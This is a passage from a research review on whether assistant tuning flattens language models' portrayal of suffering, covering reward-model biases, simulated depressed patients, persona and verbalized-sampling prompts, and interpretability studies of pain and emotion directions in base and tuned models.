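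Rewriting can keep the content of an account but change its voice. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a person who has just been through a breakup writes "I can't stop crying". A model revises this to "I cannot stop crying", which no longer sounds like someone in tears.

Tuned models aren't always too cheerful. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) reports that models playing patients for medical training express more fear, disgust and sadness than human actors do. The emotion a model expresses evidently depends a great deal on the task, so cheerfulness in one kind of writing is weak evidence that tuning has erased what the model learned about suffering.

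### Do reward models mark down negative emotion?

One possible cause of positive bias is the reward model, which scores replies during preference tuning by predicting which ones people would prefer. If reward models gave low scores to any mention of misery, tuning would make honest accounts of suffering rarer.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a short question. Positive words scored higher than negative ones when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and lower when it asked for the worst. These reward models therefore don't always penalise negative words, and can score a bleak answer highly when the question calls for one.

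Reward models may also have subtler biases. Most of those tested gave higher scores to more common words. For the question about the worst thing, eight of the ten still clearly preferred common words after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. If this preference carried over to whole replies, a stock phrase such as "take it one day at a time" would have an advantage over an unusual, specific detail that only someone suffering would mention. Christian and colleagues also note that human raters usually choose the better of two replies rather than the worse, which may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive answers. But these tests used one-word answers, and a reward model could score a full reply to a widow quite differently.

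Image generation offers a closer parallel. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for images give higher scores to cheerful, polished pictures and mark down others, even when the user asked for them. They call one result of this "toxic positivity". One widely used reward model gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical AI images made to look attractive can score between 10 and 15. The painting's low score might be due to its rough style rather than its anguish, since most of these models score lighting, colour and detail as well as emotion. Preferences about pictures also may not carry over to text, since people who don't want a distressing picture might still want an honest answer about chemotherapy.

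A small amount of preference data on a subject may be enough to change how a model writes about it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and settings such as lighthouses. These words were uncommon in published literature and pretraining text, but they appeared in a small part of the preference data that the developers had probably all used. A few hundred preferred replies about grief could set the tone of a model's writing about grief in general, much as 280 pairs of replies to puzzles changed Gemma's tone on other subjects.

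### Why base models are an imperfect comparison

All these comparisons assume that the base model reflects what it learned from people, but recent base models were also trained on web pages that people wrote with chatbots, and some developers add instruction data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last model not trained on text from earlier language models. If a base model has learned an assistant's way of talking about grief, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of assistant training.

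But exposure to such text doesn't necessarily make a base model write like an assistant. In the same benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1, which is much newer than davinci-002, best matched the style of human writing. Base OLMo also expressed frustration on text questions most often among the three base models that Soligo and colleagues tested, despite the instruction data in its training.

A base model's output also depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt seems to come from. If few of its continuations of "My husband died in March" describe grief, the reason may only be that the opening also suits other kinds of text, such as a legal question about his will. A fair test would use longer openings from real accounts and compare many continuations of each from both the base and tuned models.

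Researchers often can't run such a test on the models people use most. Alibaba has not released the base version of Qwen3-32B, so Soligo and colleagues used the older Qwen 2.5 instead. They also could not study Gemini's base model, although Gemini was the only other family with outbursts like Gemma's. Some commercial services don't let users write the opening of a model's reply. There, an outside researcher can ask a tuned model to continue a widow's diary, but it may begin with condolences instead.

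## Can a persona prompt bring the knowledge back?

If a service doesn't let users write the opening of a model's reply, they can still use a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to speak as. The woman whose sister cancelled lunch could write, "You are a 38-year-old with chronic back pain, and yesterday you went dancing. How is today going?" If tuning only hid what the model learned from people with back pain, a prompt like this should bring some of it back.

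Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients, language models that play people with depression or another condition so that trainee counsellors can practise. These models are nearly always tuned, and researchers can compare what they write with what people in distress have said.

### Building a patient from a profile

To simulate a patient, a developer puts a profile in the model's instructions, and a trainee types the counsellor's side of the conversation. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) created profiles by having GPT-4o read conversations with people who seemed depressed and fill in a form for each person. The form covers age and job, what led the person to seek help, how much they resist support, the severity of 18 symptoms, and habits of thought such as expecting catastrophe. Six experts checked a sample and accepted 85.2% of the entries, though more than half of those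 were reasonable inferences rather than things the person had said.

Simulators differ in what they add to the profile. PATIENT-Ψ adds a description, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, of the patient's beliefs and how they lead to particular thoughts and feelings. Roleplay-doh turns experts' comments into written rules, and the model checks and revises each reply against them. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes a simulated patient who misuses alcohol. The system tracks four quantities, such as the patient's confidence in resisting cravings, and updates them after everything the trainee says. But *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for palliative care, calls emotion "largely peripheral" in existing medical simulators.

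Developers usually ask clinicians whether a simulated patient seems real. For *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) built 12 depressed personas, each with a life history, a way of talking, up to four main symptoms and some sample conversations. Two clinical psychologists who had not helped with the design rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average, with 4.4 for fluency but only 3.6 for humanness. Such ratings are a reasonable check on each patient separately, but they can't show whether simulated patients differ from one another as real patients do.

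### Better by the fourth message

Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, directly compared simulated patients with people. Their 1,398 reference conversations are 923 support chats between crowd workers, 308 counselling transcripts and 167 transcripts of motivational interviews, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. They say the conversations are acted or crowdsourced because privacy rules keep real therapy recordings out of reach. For each conversation, a simulator received a profile of the patient and wrote up to 16 messages as that patient to another language model playing the counsellor.

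The team used five measures. A language model labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral, and judged whether the patient was stuck in the problem, starting to reflect on it, or showing change. The other three measures were the variety of the patient's vocabulary, message length, and the use of hesitations and words associated with depression, such as "always" and "never". The team tested seven models with both PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh.

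| | Human reference | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Messages stuck in the problem | over 40% throughout the 16 turns | falling quickly from about the third turn |
| Neutral messages | roughly 30% to 50% at each turn | almost none after the first turn |
| Spread of vocabulary scores across patients (standard deviation) | 23.8 | 6.9 to 9.8 |

Nearly all the simulated patients started out negative and became more positive by the fourth message. The real people's moods were more mixed at the start and changed more slowly. When 20 mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, they said the less realistic ones read like a "coherent story", with sophisticated vocabulary and patients who proposed their own coping strategies. The more realistic patients wrote short, hesitant messages and sometimes corrected themselves.

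A model that understood depression well should predict that a few kind messages rarely lift it. These simulators got the symptoms right but the course of the conversation wrong. Hoang and colleagues tested no base models, so this doesn't show that tuning removed the knowledge. The counsellor was also a language model, and it might have made the simulated patients progress faster by repeatedly offering insight, although the findings held with a different counsellor model. Some of the difference in length may come from the reference data, because people tend to write short messages in chat.

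Hoang and colleagues conclude that the simulation framework, meaning the method for prompting the model, affects realism more than the choice of model does. Their overall scores, out of 100, only partly support this. Using PATIENT-Ψ instead of Roleplay-doh raised the score by about 8 points on average, and helped six of the seven models. But within a single framework, the best and worst models were 15 to 22 points apart. The scores do show that greater capability was little help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beat the larger gpt-oss-120b in both frameworks, and the winner was Llama 3.1 8B with PATIENT-Ψ. (Even the winner wrote 142 words per message.)

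The framework's effect is some evidence that the knowledge is hidden rather than removed, because a prompt doesn't change the model. But the PATIENT-Ψ prompt also includes the patient's beliefs, so some of the knowledge the model seems to recover comes from the prompt.

### The average patient

Two people with equally severe depression can have different symptoms. One may be unable to sleep, while the other sleeps well but feels worthless. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested whether simulated patients differ this way. It gave 17 models a one-line persona that stated how depressed they were and had them fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). It then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score.

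Among forms with total scores between 15 and 24, at least 99% of the models' forms showed all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real people's forms. Two real people's forms also differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two forms from the same model.

A one-line persona says very little about a patient, and the study gives a formula for how much that limits the variety:

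H(X̂) ≤ I(Π; X̂) + Σₖ H(X̂ₖ | Π)

Here X̂ is the completed form, X̂ₖ is the answer to question k, and Π is the persona. H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is how much information from the persona reaches the answers. Forms can therefore differ only because the personas differ or because the answers to individual questions vary at random. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits.

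Many different patients could fit the description "someone moderately depressed", but the models mostly gave similar answers each time they played one. Their answers to a single question had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores.

Better prompts helped, but not enough. These are the median results for seven models:

| Prompt | Variety compared with real people's |
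|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% |
| Severity and a biography | 23% |
| Severity and a statement that people differ | 29% |
| TalkDep's personas | 41% |
| A target total and five real people's forms | 48% |

The researchers also gave five models a real person's answers as private background and then interviewed the models as patients. The models' answers were half to two thirds as varied as the real ones. Such interviews would be useful for training counsellors, but the researchers supplied the symptoms and the models only put them into words.

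The study's comparison with people who fake symptoms is harder to dismiss. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students were told that an injury would earn them a tuition deduction, and they filled in a questionnaire about 20 symptoms of trauma. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. So the students who were faking denied about as many symptoms as injured students did, while the models denied far fewer, even though they had presumably read far more about trauma.

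It seems unlikely that the models had learned less about trauma than these students had. More likely, they gave the typical answer to each question without using what they had learned. The students did have the advantage of being able to draw on their own bad weeks.

The models also partly reproduced the way certain symptoms of depression tend to occur together in real people. In 11 of the 17 models, the match was closer than the frequency of each symptom alone would explain, though nearly all the models matched the pattern less well than samples of real people did. When the researchers added random noise until the models' forms were as varied as people's, most of this pattern disappeared, so making a model more random doesn't make it simulate a patient better.

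The models reported unusual symptoms less often than real people did. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, they reported fainting on 21% of forms, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. They also underreported pain during intercourse. A blocklist like C4's might have removed accounts of painful sex from their training data, but it wouldn't have removed accounts of fainting. A habit of giving the typical answer would explain both. *The Average Patient* leaves open whether tuning causes that habit.

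### Does tuning put a ceiling on prompting?

Liu and colleagues argue that training general-purpose models to be positive, supportive and safe creates "an inherent ceiling" on how well they can imitate depressed speech, however carefully someone writes the prompt. Steenstra and colleagues are similarly concerned that models trained on human feedback tend to be agreeable and so play resistant patients poorly.

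Liu and colleagues trained a model, also called Eeyore, to do better than prompting could, though they did not test directly for a ceiling. They collected 3,042 conversations from Reddit threads about depression, counselling videos, crowdsourced support chats and motivational interviews. They then trained the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on these conversations to predict what the distressed person would say next, given that person's profile.

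They then used preference tuning to make the model follow its profile more closely. They used 1,933 pairs of replies and produced the worse reply in each pair by changing 30% of the profile, for instance by turning a severe symptom into a mild one. Finally, they trained the model on 250 comparisons in which mental health professionals chose between two of its replies.

Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students talked to Eeyore and to GPT-4o running PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. They rated Eeyore higher on all five scales, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was largest for not sounding like an AI and for expressing emotion subtly. An automated interviewer scored the three simulators almost equally on how well they showed the right severity of symptoms, giving Eeyore 4.29 out of 5, PATIENT-Ψ 4.28 and Roleplay-doh 4.22.

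This is weak evidence for a ceiling because Eeyore differed from its rivals in its underlying model as well as its training. The experts never talked to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which Eeyore was built on. In PSI-Bench, which reuses three of Eeyore's four sources of conversations, that Llama model came first with PATIENT-Ψ and no extra training, while OpenAI models, none of them GPT-4o, took six of the bottom seven places. Some of Eeyore's lead may therefore come from its underlying model.

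Even if the extra training did help, it could have uncovered what Llama already knew about depression or taught it something new. Eeyore improved most in its manner of speaking, which suggests the training mainly uncovered existing knowledge. But all the conversations were about depression, so a model could learn a lot from them about how depressed people talk. Liu and colleagues did not test each part of the training separately, so their results can't settle this.

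*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used a more informative design, though not for depression. It took tuned models, trained them on people's replies to questions in one domain, and tested them in another. The models' replies became harder to tell apart from people's in both domains, and their length and variety moved closer to human levels. Prompting had a smaller effect. The models probably already knew much of what they needed to write like people in the second domain, since they weren't trained on replies from it. But writing like a person is much easier than knowing what a particular illness does to someone.

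A similar test for Eeyore would train the model on ordinary people's chats about cars and cooking, then ask it to play a depressed patient. If the patient no longer cheered up by the fourth message, the training would have uncovered knowledge the model already had. If only conversations about depression had this effect, they would more likely have taught the model something new, and how much retraining it needed would then matter.

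### Speaking as a patient or about one

A model could also portray patients badly because it learned about them mostly from other people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this for 16 identities, including people with impaired vision, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They asked members of each group what it is like to belong to it in American society today, and asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged. They then checked whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

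The team used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons for each group. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24. A sighted person might well imagine that a blind person's political views center on not being able to see, and in one answer about immigration, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision who could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border".

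Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because members of a group seldom name it when they write about their lives, so text that contains the name is often by someone else. Their results for White people fit this explanation. White Americans rarely mention being White, and in 23 of the 24 comparisons the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations. The same may be true of illness. A woman with fibromyalgia might write "shower or dinner, can't do both today" without naming her condition, while a clinic's page might begin "People with fibromyalgia often experience fatigue."

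Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, showed the same problem even though its developers had removed moralising answers from its training data. This suggests that safety tuning isn't the main cause. But the model had still learned from example answers, so other parts of tuning could have contributed. All four models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

If the label is the problem, a prompt without it should help. When the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names common in that group, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of the group had written. A persona prompt for chronic pain could leave out the diagnosis and describe the person's morning.

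Bombieri and colleagues got their overly positive posts from prompts with labels, such as "Imagine you are a person with depression", followed by a request to introduce oneself and, for example, share the day's emotions. Such a request may invite a cheerful answer, but the Reddit posts they used for comparison were also self-introductions. The models also wrote less about careers and entertainment when the prompt mentioned a disability.

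### Asking for several answers with their odds

Base models give more varied answers than tuned ones, which suggests that tuning causes some of the sameness. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups and the tuned model's into 3.58. This grouping may exaggerate the difference, because two answers can make the same point in different words.

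Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer an explanation. A base model has learned from many writers, so it can treat a conversation as something any of them might have written:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next thing the person says, c is the conversation so far, and z is the kind of person speaking and their state of mind. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many values of z remain possible and the replies vary widely. On this account, tuning replaces most of these speakers with a single assistant. In a comparison of seven pairs of base and tuned models on five collections of conversations, none of them about illness, the base models predicted people's next messages better.

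Base models may not always be the better choice. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models predict people's answers more accurately on questions where people disagree, while tuned models are more accurate where most people agree. A tuned model might therefore predict well what people would say about whether a broken leg hurts, but predict badly whether a patient would want another round of chemotherapy.

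Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the people who rate answers for preference tuning. They examined 6,874 pairs of replies with equal scores for correctness, and found that raters tended to prefer the reply that a base model considered more likely. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the constant that keeps the tuned model close to the base model, the best solution becomes

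π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r is now the true quality of the reply. Suppose a base model answers a question about grief with "take it one day at a time" 60% of the time and with something less expected 40% of the time, and both are equally good. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, γ is 7. The split becomes about 94% to 6%, even though no rater thought the rarer answer was worse.

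The proposed remedy is a prompt that asks for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A model that gives the same joke whenever it is asked for one has to produce others when asked for five. In creative writing, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting.

They also measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3's 70-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. Prompts that asked for several answers with probabilities retained 66.8% of the base model's score.

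The method also helped models imitate people in conversation. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1 matched people's donations about as well as a smaller model trained on such conversations, although its language was still more complex than people's. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any tasks about illness or grief. The closest task was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". With the ordinary prompt, all three stories they print are about a woman named Elara who has vanished from her partner's bed. With the new prompt, the stories are about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

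Most of the added variety may come from asking for a long list, rather than from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 of them, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

A model can have learned a range of answers that it almost never gives when asked for just one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and one of its prompts includes the statement that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus.

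A daughter could use the same approach to ask for ten ways her father might feel in the third week of chemotherapy, with the odds of each. She would probably get a wider range of answers than if she just asked how he might feel. Nobody has checked whether such odds match what patients report, and they might instead match what people write about chemotherapy.

### Why does a simulated patient come out flat?

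Poor prompts explain part of the missing variety, since the same models produced 16% of real people's variety with one prompt and 48% with another. But *The Average Patient* tested 52 combinations of models and settings, including larger models and ones that reason before answering, and none produced more than 57%. Someone may still write a better prompt, but the most successful ones so far work largely by giving the model real patients' answers.

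Limited knowledge is a likely explanation in the case of rare conditions and groups that outsiders write about more than members do. It is less convincing for depression, which people have described at length on public forums for decades. Many of the 17 models also captured, to some extent, which symptoms of depression tend to occur together. This would be unlikely if they had learned too little about it.

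Suppression by tuning fits the general evidence best. Variety falls at identifiable stages of tuning, and a change of prompt restores much of it without retraining. For depression, however, nobody has tested base models on PSI-Bench or the PHQ-9. Several models in PSI-Bench have public base versions, and Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's conversation is enough to keep a base model speaking as that person. If the patients played by base models stayed stuck in their problems for as long as real people do, tuning would be the cause of the quick recoveries. If they also cheered up by the fourth message, the cause would more likely be the pretraining text or the prompt.

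In the meantime, the woman with the sister would probably do better to paste in a few of her sister's old messages than to ask the model to be "a chronic pain patient". The messages would give the model a specific patient to imitate, and might include words that people in pain use themselves.

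## Does a tuned model still represent pain and distress internally?

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write, and a flat reply could come from a model that has lost some knowledge or from one that isn't using it. Researchers can try to tell these two cases apart by looking at a model's internal activity. They have found that tuned models still distinguish pain and many emotions there about as well as base models do. But they have mostly looked for general signals such as "pain" or "guilt", and a model could keep those while losing more specific knowledge, such as why someone who danced on Saturday stays in bed on Sunday.

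### How to find a direction for pain

At each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, which is the model's activity at that point. If the activity differs consistently between sentences about pain and other sentences, researchers can record the difference as a direction, which is a list of the same length.

*The Pain Axis* looked for such a direction with 200 short sentences. Half of them describe pain, which the researchers define broadly enough to include grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure as well as physical pain. The other half are controls about fear, anger and disgust, bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt (such as a weighted blanket), and neutral matters. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activity h at the colon. The direction v is the average activity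 on the pain sentences P minus the average on the control sentences C:

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{s∈P} h(s) − (1/|C|) Σ_{s∈C} h(s)

The researchers then removed from v the main ways the control sentences differ from one another, since those differences have nothing to do with pain. To score a new sentence, they multiplied the model's activity on that sentence by v, number by number, and added up the products. A higher score means the activity looks more like the activity on pain sentences.

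They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 sentences of each kind, an AUC of 0.93 means that the pain sentence scores higher in 9,300 of the 10,000 possible pairs.

The study covered 25 models, 11 base and 14 tuned, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 on sentences in natural language, and from 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences the researchers hadn't used to build the direction. Base models did about as well as tuned ones, so models apparently learn this distinction in pretraining and keep it through tuning. But the test is easy enough that nearly every model scores close to 1, so a tuned model could have lost a great deal of detail about pain and still pass.

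### Pain or only the topic of pain?

Telling a sentence about grief from one about a weighted blanket takes little understanding. The researchers applied the same method to four sets of word embeddings, which ignore context, and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. Much of the separation could therefore come from the sentences' topics.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers also wrote sentences about injuries in which the person feels no pain. A direction that tracked only the topic of injury should score these as high as the pain sentences, but they scored between −0.4 and +0.3 standard deviations, compared with +0.7 to +0.9 for pain. They still scored above the other controls, so the direction does pick up some injury. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested three of the same models and found that first-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above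 their controls as the same sentences in the third person. The pronoun change alone explained little of this difference. If the direction tracked only the topic, scores would not depend so much on who is in pain.

Who is in pain matters even more in conversations. *The Pain Axis* scored 420 short conversations on several directions and expressed each score in standard deviations from the model's own average. In some, the user insulted, threatened or kept rejecting the model. In others, the user was grieving, abused, in crisis or in physical pain.

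| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain direction scored lower for suffering users than for people asking factual questions or making small talk. Conversations with users who had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 21 types. But the fear and negative-emotion directions scored more than one standard deviation higher for suffering users than in neutral conversations, so the models' internal activity did reflect these users' distress.

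One possible explanation is that the pain direction tracks harm to whoever is about to speak. The researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply. Harm aimed at the user then scored +0.46, and the assistant's own suffering scored −0.52. Telling the models that they were a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot changed little. The researchers regard these tests as exploratory, and Ferrara's measurements complicate them. Ferrara aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user. Harm to the assistant scored highest in some early and middle layers, but harm to the other two scored higher in most later layers.

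If the direction tracks the speaker's own state, it should be more active when a model continues a patient's diary than when the patient's sister asks for advice. In that case, a low score on the sister's question would not show whether the model knows how people with back pain live.

### What the direction makes models write

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activity while it writes. In *The Pain Axis*, researchers steered all 25 models with the pain direction on 50 dull prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". At low strength, the models wrote that they felt trapped or lost. At higher strength, they called themselves worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest strength, most wrote nonsense. Base and tuned models went through the same stages.

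Bodily language was almost absent. Ferrara's test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, with no words for physical pain in any of 160 completions. *The Pain Axis* suggests that physical pain may matter less in the training data, or that a system without a body has little use for representing it. The method may also contribute, since physical pain is only one of the five kinds of pain averaged to get the direction. The researchers also subtracted harmless bodily sensations along with the other controls, which could remove some of the bodily component. The three models they checked completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain", so the models evidently have information about bodily pain that this direction doesn't bring out. Much of the testimony about chronic illness is about the body.

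The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of the tuned models' steered outputs but only 0.8% of the base models'. If tuning had made models avoid such words in general, the tuned models should have used them less often than the base models. The count is narrow because outputs in both groups often expressed despair without using either word, but it suggests that tuned models can still use words for pain.

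### Emotions in Claude before and after post-training

Testimony about illness or loss contains many feelings besides pain, so a single direction for pain covers only part of it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories, averaged its internal activity on them, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

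These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores changed with the dose.

The team then compared Claude with its base model. They gave both models neutral questions and emotionally difficult messages, and measured all 171 emotions just before the assistant's reply. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the difficult messages. A correlation of 0.67 means the base model's scores predict about 45% of the variation in the tuned model's. Post-training therefore left a recognisable pattern but changed it a good deal, and changed it more on the difficult messages.

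Post-training raised the scores for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The changes were similar on neutral and difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), which looks more like a general change of mood than a loss specific to suffering. In one example, a user has stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot listens. The directions for "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active in both models, but post-training moved the scores from "elated" towards "weary" and "gloomy". The tuned model began its reply with concern, while the base model first said it was "honored by your trust".

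This is reweighting, because the same emotions are present at different strengths. But the activity was measured just before the reply, so it probably reflects the tone the assistant is about to take. A gloomier score doesn't necessarily mean the model understands the lonely user better or worse.

Sofroniew and colleagues also used the same set of directions, or probes, for both models. If post-training had changed how the model represents guilt, a probe built for the old or the new form would measure guilt poorly in one of the models, and the comparison couldn't distinguish that from a change in how active guilt was. They state that they assumed the directions keep their meaning, and cite other evidence for this. The assumption needs checking, since even the small repair that made Gemma calmer changed activity in its middle layers.

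### Measuring each model with its own directions

Hollowell (2026) avoided this problem in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* by building the 171 directions separately in the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell then asked whether the emotions were related to one another in the same way in both versions, for instance whether guilt was as close to shame, and as far from joy, in the tuned model as in the base model.

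The models arranged emotions in nearly the same way. When each model's similarities between every pair of emotions were put in a table, the correlation between two models' tables exceeded 0.99 in every planned comparison. In all six models, the main dimension along which emotions differed correlated with how pleasant people find them, at 0.71 to 0.78. Tuning brought the models slightly closer to people's ratings of pleasantness and slightly further from their ratings of intensity. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had already found the pleasantness dimension in the largest base model, so it doesn't depend on assistant training.

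In all three model sizes, "regretful" was among the five emotions that tuning displaced most, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. Regret and guilt are common in accounts of loss. But this finding was exploratory, and a follow-up test found no general effect on self-conscious moral emotions such as guilt. That test included only seven such emotions, so it could have missed even a large effect. The shift in Claude's mood doesn't seem to be general either. In the largest Gemma, "reflective" was among the ten emotions whose scores on neutral conversations tuning lowered most.

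Studies that use different measures find larger changes. *Whether, Not Which* measured how tightly texts with the same emotion cluster together inside a model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tuning raised the score from 0.04 to 0.09 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and lowered it from 0.09 to 0.04 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. All of these scores indicate weak clustering, and the opposite results suggest that the effect depends on the model family. Hollowell averaged over 1,200 stories for each emotion, which could easily hide changes in how a model handles individual texts.

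The source of the stories is a bigger problem for the question about testimony, because a tuned model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote all 205,200 stories in Hollowell's study and also wrote the stories for Sofroniew and colleagues. If tuned models leave things out when they write about grief, the text researchers use to look for grief in models will lack them too. A base model and its tuned version could then represent grief in Claude's stories almost identically but still represent the grief in widows' own writing differently.

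Some evidence suggests that the directions carry over to human writing. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, report that emotional structure inside models generalises to eight real-world datasets in five languages. But according to Hollowell, a 2026 paper by the same researchers found that human-written text distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more in tuned models than in base models. Much of the detail in testimony lies in the differences between neighbouring emotions, such as being sad that someone has died and being relieved, then ashamed of the relief.

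### Facts that models know but don't say

Emotion words are labels, and a model needs more than labels to predict what a patient will do. Researchers have studied facts in more detail. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for the places inside a model where it holds a fact. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then ran it again, but replaced the activity at one token and one layer with the activity from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If this made the answer "TRUE" more likely, that place carried some of the fact. Their measure was

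M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

after each replacement. The maps of important places in Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base model and its tuned version, on all seven sets of statements.

The team also copied activity between the base and tuned models. Copying from the base model to the tuned model nearly always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The tuned model could therefore still use the base model's way of representing a fact, and had also developed new ways that the base model couldn't use. A direction that separates true from false statements stayed much the same after tuning, but the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. This fits the idea that safety tuning adds a way of refusing and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

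The maps show where each model represents facts but not how strongly, because the researchers rescaled each model's map to its own range. If tuning weakened a fact's representation everywhere by the same proportion, the map would not change. The statements tested covered cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and some facts from the tuning data. Knowledge of how people with chronic pain behave may not survive tuning as well as facts like these.

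To find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, researchers need a definition of knowing that doesn't depend on what the model says. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose that a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question q, they take every pair Ω of a right answer a and a wrong answer ã, and count how often a scoring method S prefers the right one:

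K(q) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[ S(q, a) > S(q, ã) ]

The scoring method can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or that it outputs "True" when asked to check it. For an internal method, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

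In one example, researchers asked the tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them put three of eight pairs in the correct order. The probe ordered all eight correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

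The researchers tested about 1,700 questions on three tuned models. The internal method found more knowledge than the best external method in every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the internal method ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. So even if a model doesn't mention the pattern of good and bad days in a thousand replies, tuning may not have removed it.

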